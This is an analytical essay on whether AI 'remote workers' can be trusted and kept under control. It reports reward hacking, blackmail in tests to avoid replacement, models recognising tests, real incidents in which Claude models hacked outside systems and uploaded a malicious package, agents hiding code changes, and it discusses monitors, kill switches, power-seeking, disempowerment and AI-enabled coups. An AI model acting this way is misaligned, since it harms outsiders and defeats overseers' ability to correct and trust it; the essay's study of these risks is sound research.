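Aschenbrenner's own account of training gives a reason to worry about the worker too. In his first chapter he writes that the ability to carry out long projects "will require a new kind of training", and guesses that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough. In his chapter on alignment, he warns that large-scale reinforcement learning on long tasks will produce unpredictable behaviour. Systems may learn to lie or seek power simply because doing so succeeds.

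He makes the connection himself, saying that people who picture a smarter chatbot underestimate the danger, because unhobbling leads to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Yet his description of the drop-in worker, the part most readers remember, presents a colleague who can work alone for weeks and omits how it learned to do so.

He could reply that the worker would get only a little reinforcement learning, and its successors a dangerous amount. Developers have since used much more of it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) says that AI companies have "really started scaling" reinforcement learning that rewards results, and that nobody should assume older safety training will carry over as well as it used to.

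Aschenbrenner illustrates the danger with a deliberately simplified example. Developers start with a powerful model that has learned only from text, and train it by trial and error to run a business and make money. The model tries different strategies, perhaps over a simulated year, and training strengthens the ones that earn most. If it tries fraud and earns more that way, training strengthens the fraud and the patterns of thinking that led to it, even though nobody asked for fraud.

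Some invented figures show what preventing this would take. Say that honest trading scores 100. Fraud scores 150 if it goes unnoticed and −100 if the developers catch it, which they do with probability p. The average score for fraud is then

150(1 − p) − 100p = 150 − 250p

Honesty scores better than fraud only when p, the share of frauds that developers catch, is above 0.2. Below that, they are training the model to commit fraud. A model that learned to cheat only where checks were rare would score better still. Aschenbrenner fears this kind of system, which behaves well while people are watching and differently when they aren't.

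Aschenbrenner proposes adding what he calls side constraints, rules such as "don't lie" and "don't break the law" that apply whatever the goal is. Developers can train a model to follow them only if they can recognize violations. Aschenbrenner expects people to lose that ability once AI is much smarter than they are, but long projects could make violations hard to spot sooner. A manager might be able to understand every step of three weeks' work but have no time to read it, especially if the agent finished it in a day and has handed in ten other projects. Employers also want an agent that can work alone for weeks largely so that they don't have to supervise it.

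In practice, developers mostly train models on shorter tasks that a program can score, such as repairing software until it passes a set of tests. The equivalent of fraud on these tasks is reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, such as by changing the tests and leaving the software broken. Such cheating is common enough to have complicated METR's measurements. Cheating on a test is still very different from seeking power over people, and the main theoretical dispute about AI's aims is whether training would lead a model to seek power.

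### Whether capable systems would seek power

Some researchers think a model trained to obey has nothing in it that would make it rebel. Amodei attributes this view to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. A good argument for it is that humans evolved ambition because our ancestors competed for food, mates and status, and those who didn't care about these things left fewer descendants. Language models didn't evolve this way. Developers select them for doing what users ask, and lose customers if they release a disobedient one. On this view, an AI worker is like a far more capable robot vacuum cleaner, with nothing in its design that could make it turn on its owner. Daily experience mostly supports this. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and would be useless for this if it regularly pursued its own plans instead.

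Unlike a vacuum cleaner, however, a language model learns from the internet. Before developers train it to be obedient, it learns to predict text by and about people who lie, scheme and rebel, including many stories in which AI does so. The later training strengthens whatever the scorers take to be obedience, and they are sometimes wrong. Amodei answers LeCun's view by listing what AI systems have already done in tests, including deception, blackmail and cheating, which makes it hard to argue that such behavior can't happen.

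The opposite view is that capable AI will seek power almost whatever its goals are. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. An important step in the argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with nearly every goal, and that a system people have switched off can't achieve any. Training a model on thousands of different tasks may therefore teach it to seek power, because power helps with most of them. The model could then treat the real world as one more task and seek power there too, at people's expense.

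Amodei thinks people who make this argument mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He has spent over a decade watching neat predictions about AI behaviour turn out wrong. He says the argument assumes a system that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Real models learn a wide range of humanlike characters, or personas, from the text they read, and later training seems mostly to select among these. Later training can also teach a model how to do its tasks, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

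Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* calls part of this a straw man. It quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that a system with a hundred goals would behave like a system with one. Theorists talk about a machine that wants only paperclips because the calculation is easier to follow. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict, and especially useful to a system that is unsure what it will want later. He also doesn't think a system has to judge everything by its consequences to seek power. One that cared about virtue could conclude that it would do more good with more power, and one that followed strict rules could gather power within them. He accepts that today's models are psychologically complicated, but expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over it" and act optimally.

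Mowshowitz is right about the number of goals, since having several ambitions doesn't make a person less interested in money. But he concedes something important in his point about rules, because ambitious employees gather power within the rules every day, and that isn't a takeover. The remaining question is whether a system's rules would still constrain it as its abilities grew. As evidence that they wouldn't, Mowshowitz says that people who become very advanced in an area start to act optimally in it. Chess players do this when they play chess, but becoming a grandmaster doesn't make them more ruthless in the rest of their lives.

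The argument also applies to some jobs more than others. An agent that has to reconcile a set of accounts by Friday gains almost nothing from controlling a bank, while one told to make a company grow for the next ten years could use nearly unlimited resources. Drop-in remote workers would start with jobs closer to the first, but employers would have good commercial reasons to give them broader, longer-term goals.

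Amodei worries that training produces many strange behaviours, for many reasons, even without a general drive for power. He expects some to be persistent and coherent, because developers are deliberately making models more coherent so that they can finish longer tasks, and some of those to be destructive. A model might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that people deserve to die for how they treat animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else, or behave like a paranoid or violent character. Mowshowitz considers Amodei's claim so modest as to be obvious. It is also hard to test, because Amodei gives no probability for any of it, but experiments can show whether training produces such behaviour and how easily developers can remove it.

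### The blackmail tests and their causes

In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several companies fictional dilemmas in which they could do something harmful to achieve a goal or avoid replacement. In the best-known version, a model handles an organisation's email and has been assigned the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the messages that the organisation is about to wipe it, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Models from the other leading developers often resorted to blackmail too.

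In a typical case, the model wrote that being decommissioned would permanently end its ability to serve its goal, acknowledged that using the affair could count as blackmail, and went ahead. Kutasov and colleagues, who investigated the cause at Anthropic, considered whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, either in the part meant to make Claude helpful and harmless or in the part meant to make it capable. They concluded that the main problem was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. In their view, when the model was placed in an office with an email account, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text and continued the scenario as if it were the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. They found this explanation more convincing than instrumental convergence, which the model's reasoning resembles.

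Two findings support this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name would make no difference to a system that was simply calculating how to reach its goal. The second finding is that further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness made the behaviour less common. So in this case the harm came from turning a chatbot into an agent without extending its safety training, rather than from the mechanism in Aschenbrenner's money-making example. This is still a problem for employers, because developers make remote workers by turning chatbots into agents.

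The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour from Sonnet 4. They measured its average rate of misconduct in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
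| About 85 million tokens of the same | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Examples of good conduct barely helped, though they closely resembled the tests, while examples that included good reasons helped a great deal. The result in the last row is the most encouraging because in that training the AI only advised a user who faced a dilemma, so the improvement had to carry over to a very different situation. In a separate experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

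Anthropic also found that a test score can mislead an employer about how trustworthy a model is. It had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. But in situations unlike the tests, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Their improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training was in harmlessness. Similarly, in Anthropic's later work on automated alignment research, AI agents reduced ten kinds of misconduct in small models, but Anthropic didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers would also train a commercial AI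 worker to get results, so they most need to know whether good conduct survives long training of that kind.

### A model that learned to cheat

Another Anthropic experiment is closer to Aschenbrenner's example. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible and scored well. It learned to cheat, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei's explanation is that the model had decided it must be a "bad person" and behaved like one. The researchers then told the model instead to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the training environments. The wider misconduct stopped, since cheating no longer conflicted with being good.

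The score did not reward the wider misconduct, so the experiment supports Aschenbrenner's fear that rewarding results can change more than the behaviour that earns the reward. It also supports Amodei's view, since few people would have predicted the result or guessed that a change of wording would fix it. It gives less support to the idea that every capable system ends up seeking power, because the same cheating led to different characters depending on what the model had been told about cheating beforehand.

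### Whether the tests entrap models

Critics object that such experiments are traps. The blackmail scenario supplies a goal, a threat to that goal and one obvious way to fight back, and any reader can guess how the story is supposed to continue. It helps their case that a member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026).

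Amodei replies that ordinary training may also contain traps that developers may recognize only afterwards. For instance, a model learns that it should obey people and avoid various bad acts, and then reads about many people committing those acts. He points out that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training environments, which nobody had built to provoke bad behaviour.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the tests prove nothing. A bank that found a clerk willing to blackmail a colleague when cornered wouldn't be reassured to learn that the situation had been staged. But a 96% blackmail rate in a scenario designed to invite blackmail gives an employer almost no basis for estimating how often an agent would try it in a year of ordinary office work.

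Tests can also make a model look better behaved than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it treated a test as a real situation, its behaviour got worse.

### Misconduct on real systems

Since the summer of 2026, evidence has also come from outside tests set in fictional offices. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. All four began as hacking exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The models worked without human direction for 10 to 34 hours.

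In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email service, registered with PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

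Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it withdrew that reading after further experiments. When researchers restarted the model at various points with stronger signs that the internet was real, it became more willing to mention possible harm but stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls the model's reasoning biased because it interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. It also calls the model reckless for being willing to risk harm for the sake of the task.

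Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway. The company had the same name as the fictional target, so the model assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised the systems were real, but in most reruns it kept going.

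Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. It also searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other incident as severe. This suggests that such behaviour is rare overall, although Anthropic first looked for signs of internet access, and an agent without access had little chance to harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that, in tests run inside its own security software, no model had broken through the barrier to reach forbidden outside resources, though models had used openings that people left by mistake.

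The behaviour is common in some circumstances. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. When Anthropic recreated parts of the earlier incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated.

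Hacking exercises are a poor guide to office work because they ask a model to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from more ordinary tasks. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required payment or a token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic rates these cases as much less severe, with minimal effects. In one case, reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform sample tasks on random web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and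 never forwarded it to detectives.

Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. Neither side of the theoretical dispute predicted it very well. People who think obedient systems are safe expected no harm without a harmful instruction, but the models did harm by pursuing their instructions too far. People who expect power-seeking can point to Mythos 5, which sought money, accounts and passwords as a means to an end, but it sought them only for the exercise. The models pursued their assignment but ignored the employer's other aims, which Aschenbrenner calls side constraints, such as staying within the law and leaving strangers' computers alone.

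It is uncertain whether reinforcement learning caused this. Anthropic found biased reasoning during training, but it didn't become more common as training went on, and the company identified no single cause. Adding more alignment exercises reduced it. Anthropic was studying its own products, so METR's independent investigation will be a useful check. Anthropic agreed to open its records for that investigation and let staff share confidential information.

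### What "employee" and "genius" suggest about motives

Calling an AI an employee encourages people to assume it has a human employee's motives. Most workers want their wages and a good reference, and fear dismissal or prison. They also had about twenty years of upbringing before anyone hired them, so an employer rarely has to explain that winning a contract doesn't justify breaking into a competitor's office. An AI worker has no salary to lose, and gets its sense of what is off limits from training that may not have covered the situation. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the models could attack. Human experts who had been told the internet was unreachable might also have been fooled for a while, but most would have stopped to ask before publishing malicious software.

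The comparison also leads managers to look for the wrong faults. Employees who misbehave often do too little work or take something for themselves, and companies use timesheets and expense checks to catch them. The AI misconduct on real systems came mostly from trying too hard to finish the task. A manager who sees an agent working through the night and getting past every obstacle may take this for dedication. Amodei describes an AI that asks for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would, but developers have to train that habit, and training that rewards finished tasks may discourage it.

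Some agents also act against their instructions. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a model that pursues a motivation of its own, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. Its case studies include agents that altered records and hid a code change. These cases look more like ordinary dishonesty at work, but a manager might not see what the agent stood to gain, because protecting another model brings it no money or promotion.

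The ability to prove theorems does not imply that an AI will resent taking orders or that it will see what is right. The word "genius" can mislead people into expecting either, since some associate it with pride and independence and others with moral insight. A model can also use its reasoning ability to justify what it is already doing. Mythos 5 wrongly argued that its surroundings were simulated, and its argument would have convinced one of Anthropic's new automated monitors, which reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness.

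## How people could lose control of an AI workforce, rebellious or obedient

To take over, AIs would need the opportunity as well as the ability and inclination. Companies and governments have long experience limiting what untrustworthy people can do, and people who picture AI as an employee or a country may expect the same methods to work on it.

### Which checks would still work

| Check | How it restrains people or states | What changes with AI workers |
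|---|---|---|
| Wages | Workers behave well to keep their income | An AI has no income to lose |
| Dismissal | Fear of losing a job deters misconduct | A company can stop a copy at once, but the replacement may be identical |
| Law | People fear fines and prison | Courts can punish the developer or employer, but not the AI |
| Reputation | A bad reference follows a worker for years | The developer has a reputation to protect, but a copy doesn't |
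| Colleagues | Other staff can refuse to help, or report a crime | Copies may all refuse or all comply |
| Limited speed | A person can do only so much between inspections | An agent can do years of work in that time |
| Deterrence | A state fears retaliation against its people and cities | AI systems have neither, and victims may not know whom to blame |
| Borders | A state can keep foreigners out | The AI is already inside companies' networks |

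People respond to wages, law and reputation because they have something to lose. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that civil and criminal law usually guides people by threatening sanctions, and argues that trying to motivate autonomous AI agents is futile. Courts can still fine the company that built or used the agent, which gives the company a reason to train and supervise it better. But the threat of a fine changes the agent's behavior only to the extent that the company knows how to train and supervise it.

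Some people propose letting AI systems own property so that they have a reason not to seize people's. In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that these systems would want property in general to stay secure, because seizing what people own might damage the capital markets. People could then live entirely off their investments. This would work only if AI systems expected that they might be the next to lose their property, but governments have often confiscated one group's wealth while protecting everyone else's.

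A company can dismiss an AI agent more easily than a human worker, in seconds and without notice, but dismissal is a weaker punishment for the agent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), which adapts regulators' methods for fighting cartels, notes that agents can evade sanctions because copying or modifying them costs almost nothing. Stopping the agent that misbehaved also leaves its copies running.

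Human slowness limits how much harm a dishonest employee can do between reviews. A bookkeeper, for example, can falsify only so many invoices in a month. An AI agent working around the clock at ten times human speed, the low end of Amodei's range, would do 180 forty-hour weeks of human work between monthly reviews. Someone would have to review its work continuously, which in practice means using other software.

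Deterrence requires a government to know who attacked it. The research organisation RAND ran an exercise in which participants played a US National Security Council committee responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a key need that emerged was to identify the attacker correctly. Even if the government identified the agents, it would have nothing obvious to threaten, because the agents have no cities and their computers might belong to companies in friendly countries.

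The checks on human employees that carry over best to AI workers are the ones that work regardless of the worker's goals. A company can keep an agent out of the payments system, record everything it does and cut it off, all more thoroughly than it could with a person.

### What "datacenter" suggests about switching AI off

An AI workforce may be harder to switch off than the word "datacenter" suggests, because its copies may be spread across many sites. Shutdown is easier if only the developer runs the model, since the company could stop serving it everywhere at once. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no red button exists, and that developers are still experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents responsible and shut down the resources they use.

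Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu's office says would require frontier AI companies to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down advanced models in an emergency. This would help with copies that the companies control, but not with a downloadable model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may be running on computers its developer doesn't know about. Nor would it help with a stolen or escaped copy of any other model, although that copy would still need expensive chips and someone to pay for them.

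The owner also has to be willing to use the switch. Suppose one model does a third of a country's office work. Switching it off would interrupt payrolls, insurance claims and hospital supplies. A government that was sure of a catastrophe would do it anyway, but one that thought there was a 5% chance of trouble might leave the agents running while it waited for better evidence. People could therefore lose the practical ability to stop an AI workforce even if every copy stayed in its datacenter.

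### A thousand employees or a thousand copies

Human colleagues restrain one another partly because they differ. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each with an independent 1% chance of having a serious hidden flaw, such as a willingness to steal when nobody is looking. About ten will be flawed. The chance that none is flawed is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so the company almost certainly has some flawed employees. The chance that all 1,000 are flawed is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

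Now suppose that the company replaces them with 1,000 copies of a model that has the same 1% chance of being flawed.

| | 1,000 independent employees | 1,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number flawed | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none is flawed | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all are flawed | Practically zero | 1% |

The average is the same, but companies design their controls for human employees. If a payment needs two signatures and each employee independently has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that both signers are dishonest is 1 in 10,000. If both signatures come from copies of one model, the chance is still 1 in 100, because the second signature adds no protection against a flaw that the copies share.

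One large advantage of copies is that testing one tests them all, so a developer can examine a model far more thoroughly than a company could examine 1,000 recruits. If the tests caught nine flaws in ten, a model that passed would have about a 0.1% chance of being flawed. If a flaw turned up later, the developer could correct it in every copy. This advantage depends on flaws showing up in tests, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

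The example also exaggerates how alike copies are. A copy's earlier experiences can change how it behaves, as Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident showed. A flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances would affect only the copies in those circumstances. A thousand flawed copies would be a conspiracy only if they also acted together.

### Whether AI systems would balance one another

A company could reduce this risk by buying its agents from several developers and using one developer's model to check another's. Just as human societies regularly rely on their members to keep one another in check, a world with many AI systems might be fairly safe even if some were hostile, because the others could help people stop them.

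Amodei doubts it would work as well for AI. People vary widely, but AI companies broadly share training and alignment methods, so their models may fail together. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of producing a flawed model. If these risks are independent, the chance that all five models are flawed is one in ten billion. But if half of each developer's risk comes from a training method they all use, that chance rises to about 0.5%, and adding more developers who use the same method won't lower it.

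There is some evidence that models from different companies make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Possible reasons include overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar designs.

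These correlations probably overstate the problem. When something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters will have put its probability too low, so good human forecasters would make correlated errors too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that models agree "too much" only relative to some baseline, and shows that changing the baseline can drastically change the conclusion. Models that tend to misjudge the same elections also won't necessarily share a willingness to betray an employer, which is a very different trait.

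Shared judgment can do harm even without any betrayal. If every employer screens applications with the same software, an applicant it wrongly rejects will be rejected everywhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising this problem in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

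Amodei adds that a few hostile systems might defeat many friendly ones if the available technology favours attackers. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) warns, as Karnofsky did, that AI systems might side with one another, and also that a single system with something to gain from seizing power could destabilise all the rest. The second worry seems too strong as a general rule, since plenty of human groups would gain from seizing power and don't try because others would stop them. Using models from several developers is worthwhile, and in the example it halves the chance that every model is flawed. But a company that does so should not expect its agents to be as independent of one another as its staff were.

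### Institutions that no longer need people

All of these dangers come from AI workers that misbehave. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could also lose control to systems that do what they are told and never plan to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
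2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Economic, political and cultural power affect one another, so a loss of influence in one area spreads to the others.
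6. If this goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence decisions, and may even struggle to meet their basic needs.

Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. You can buy a cup of coffee because you earn money and because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it. If AI does most of the work, workers will no longer receive most of the income unless somebody redistributes it.

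Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Officials use their judgment in applying rules, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies and used AI to keep order would have less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

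Kulveit and colleagues think competition would make this hard to resist, because a company that supervised its AI closely would lose business to one that didn't, and countries would face similar pressure. Some remedies could make people more dependent. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, citizens lose the leverage they had over the government as taxpayers and come to rely on it for money.

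The two images support only the starting point of this argument, that AI could do the work. AGI in Aschenbrenner's sense would be enough to replace office workers, but replacing nurses and police officers would also take robots. The argument also requires that employers and governments actually replace people, that institutions serve people mainly because they need people's work, and that people be unable to reverse the change once they notice it.

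The evidence that institutions serve people because they depend on them comes largely from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison to argue that governments should tax AI now, before they lose the incentive to look after people. It overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries are fairly rich, and their governments have spent much of the oil money on public jobs and subsidies. But their citizens can't vote their rulers out, so the comparison supports the milder fear that people could be comfortable but powerless.

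Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it is still a democracy. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that countries can keep democratic control if they establish it early enough. Retired people are another counterexample, since governments court their votes long after they stop working. However, a government that neglects its pensioners still has to answer to their working children.

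### Ownership, votes and resistance

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, finds the economic argument unconvincing as it stands. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he accepts that wages would end but points out that some people would still earn a large income from capital. They could have AI manage it, so they needn't fall behind even though they understand markets less well than AI does. On this view, AI's owners would remain in charge and the risk is to everyone else, because by default the owners would be a small fraction of humanity.

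Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it, so it can't replace political control. Voters could tax the owners or give every citizen a share in AI companies. But they would need to do this while politicians still had to listen to them, and the owners would have the money to lobby against it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this kind of scenario shows a society sliding towards disaster with no real opposition. Every feedback loop in it makes things worse, whereas people who feel threatened usually organise, strike and vote for someone else. This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but less reason to think it would end well, because Jedlička also expects that the mere anticipation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

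Even a severe loss of influence might be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. The British monarchy shows that formal authority can long outlast real power, since ministers still govern in the king's name. But English kings lost their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution rather than through gradual drift, and the winners were people who wanted power for themselves.

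The argument for gradual disempowerment needs a reason why people couldn't take power back. One reason would be that the army and police no longer depended on human recruits. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument involve either misaligned AI or a few people gaining power over everyone else, and he has studied how a few people might gain such power.

### Coups that need almost nobody

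Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Their reasoning can be put in five steps:

1. Seizing a government and keeping it has always required many people's cooperation, including soldiers, officials and technicians.
2. Some of those people may refuse, leak the plan or change sides.
3. AI could do their jobs, so plotters would no longer need them.
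4. The plotters could make the AI loyal to themselves, or keep the most capable systems for their own use.
5. Nobody else would be strong enough to stop them in time.

Coups have failed because people ordered to carry them out refused. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt to depose Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

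Replacing such people with copies of one model matters because the copies would tend to make the same choice. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If it needs 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of refusing to take part, and they all choose alike, there is a 99% chance that none of them refuses. Real plotters choose people they trust, and soldiers tend to do what their comrades do, so human plots succeed much more often than this calculation suggests. But if a developer trained a model that was 99% certain to refuse, a would-be dictator's whole workforce would probably refuse together.

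Skilled people often have good reasons to refuse to help with harmful plans. Amodei argues that someone with the training to release a plague probably has a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so is unlikely to want to kill huge numbers of people. An obedient AI could supply skilled help to someone who does want to, or to a politician who can't find enough competent accomplices.

A head of state might openly commission AI systems that obey him instead of the law. An employee of an AI company might train a secret loyalty into a model that the armed forces later adopt. Or a small group might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

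The drop-in remote worker makes it plausible that AI could replace the analysts, programmers and officials in a plot. People would still have to occupy the ministries, and replacing soldiers would take large numbers of drones or robots. Neither essay's definition specifies whom the AI obeys. An agent that did whatever its manager asked would help commit treason, which a new employee doesn't normally agree to do. The most demanding premise is that nobody could respond in time, because it requires the plotters to have a large lead in AI or control of most of the armed forces. The small gaps between today's leading models are evidence against such a lead.

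Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and that outsiders inspect models for secret loyalties. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to seize power.

Armies may not want weapons that can refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI that controls dangerous weapons can allow the kind of disobedience that people are capable of, and suggests that if it can't, perhaps nobody should build it. An AI that never refuses would carry out even criminal orders, but one that acts on its own judgment may be hard to control. A reasonable compromise is an AI that may decline to act, as a soldier can refuse to fire, but never resists correction or shutdown.

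A dictator would also have to trust the AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that autonomous AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because agents can break the law and undermine the regime while automation leaves more citizens redundant and disaffected. A ruler who replaced his generals with AI would risk betrayal by the AI instead. That risk might deter a cautious ruler, but it is less likely to deter people who attempt coups, since they are rarely cautious.

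### Control as ordinary work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing. But they distinguish capability from power (the ability to change one's surroundings) and argue that people can stop capable systems from acquiring much power.

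"AI as Normal Technology" recommends controlling AI through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives each system only the access its task requires. It argues against having a person approve every decision, because the person would either approve things without checking them or slow the company down until a less careful competitor beat it. It predicts that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to overseeing machines. Companies would have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, for example, Waymo had the best safety record and did well, while Cruise and Uber's programme failed partly because of poor safety.

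Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work. If AI spreads this slowly, people will have time to notice that they are losing influence and respond. But a drop-in remote worker would need no such redesign, so Narayanan and Kapoor have to argue either that no such worker is coming soon or that employers won't trust it when it arrives. The first argument has held up so far, since no model yet meets the definition.

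They believe people would come to trust a system only in stages, letting it make consequential decisions after it had done well on less important work. Most companies would probably do this, but a system can also get access by accident, as Mythos 5 did.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts about the limits of AI have become harder to defend. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events. In summer 2026 the ten best bots were in a statistical tie with ten professional forecasters, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. That is consistent with the prediction, but the bots had trailed badly in spring 2025, so the trend is against it. They also predicted that AI wouldn't be much better than people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues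 found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People often give to charity gladly, so this doesn't quite test the prediction. It still matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal, because supervisors can't control an AI that can talk them out of their objections.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so they don't answer the argument about coups. They worry about the concentration of power and the decline of democracy, which they consider more likely than a robot rebellion. They would respond by making powerful AI more widely available, which would make it harder for one group to have sole access to the best systems but would also leave more copies that no one could shut off.

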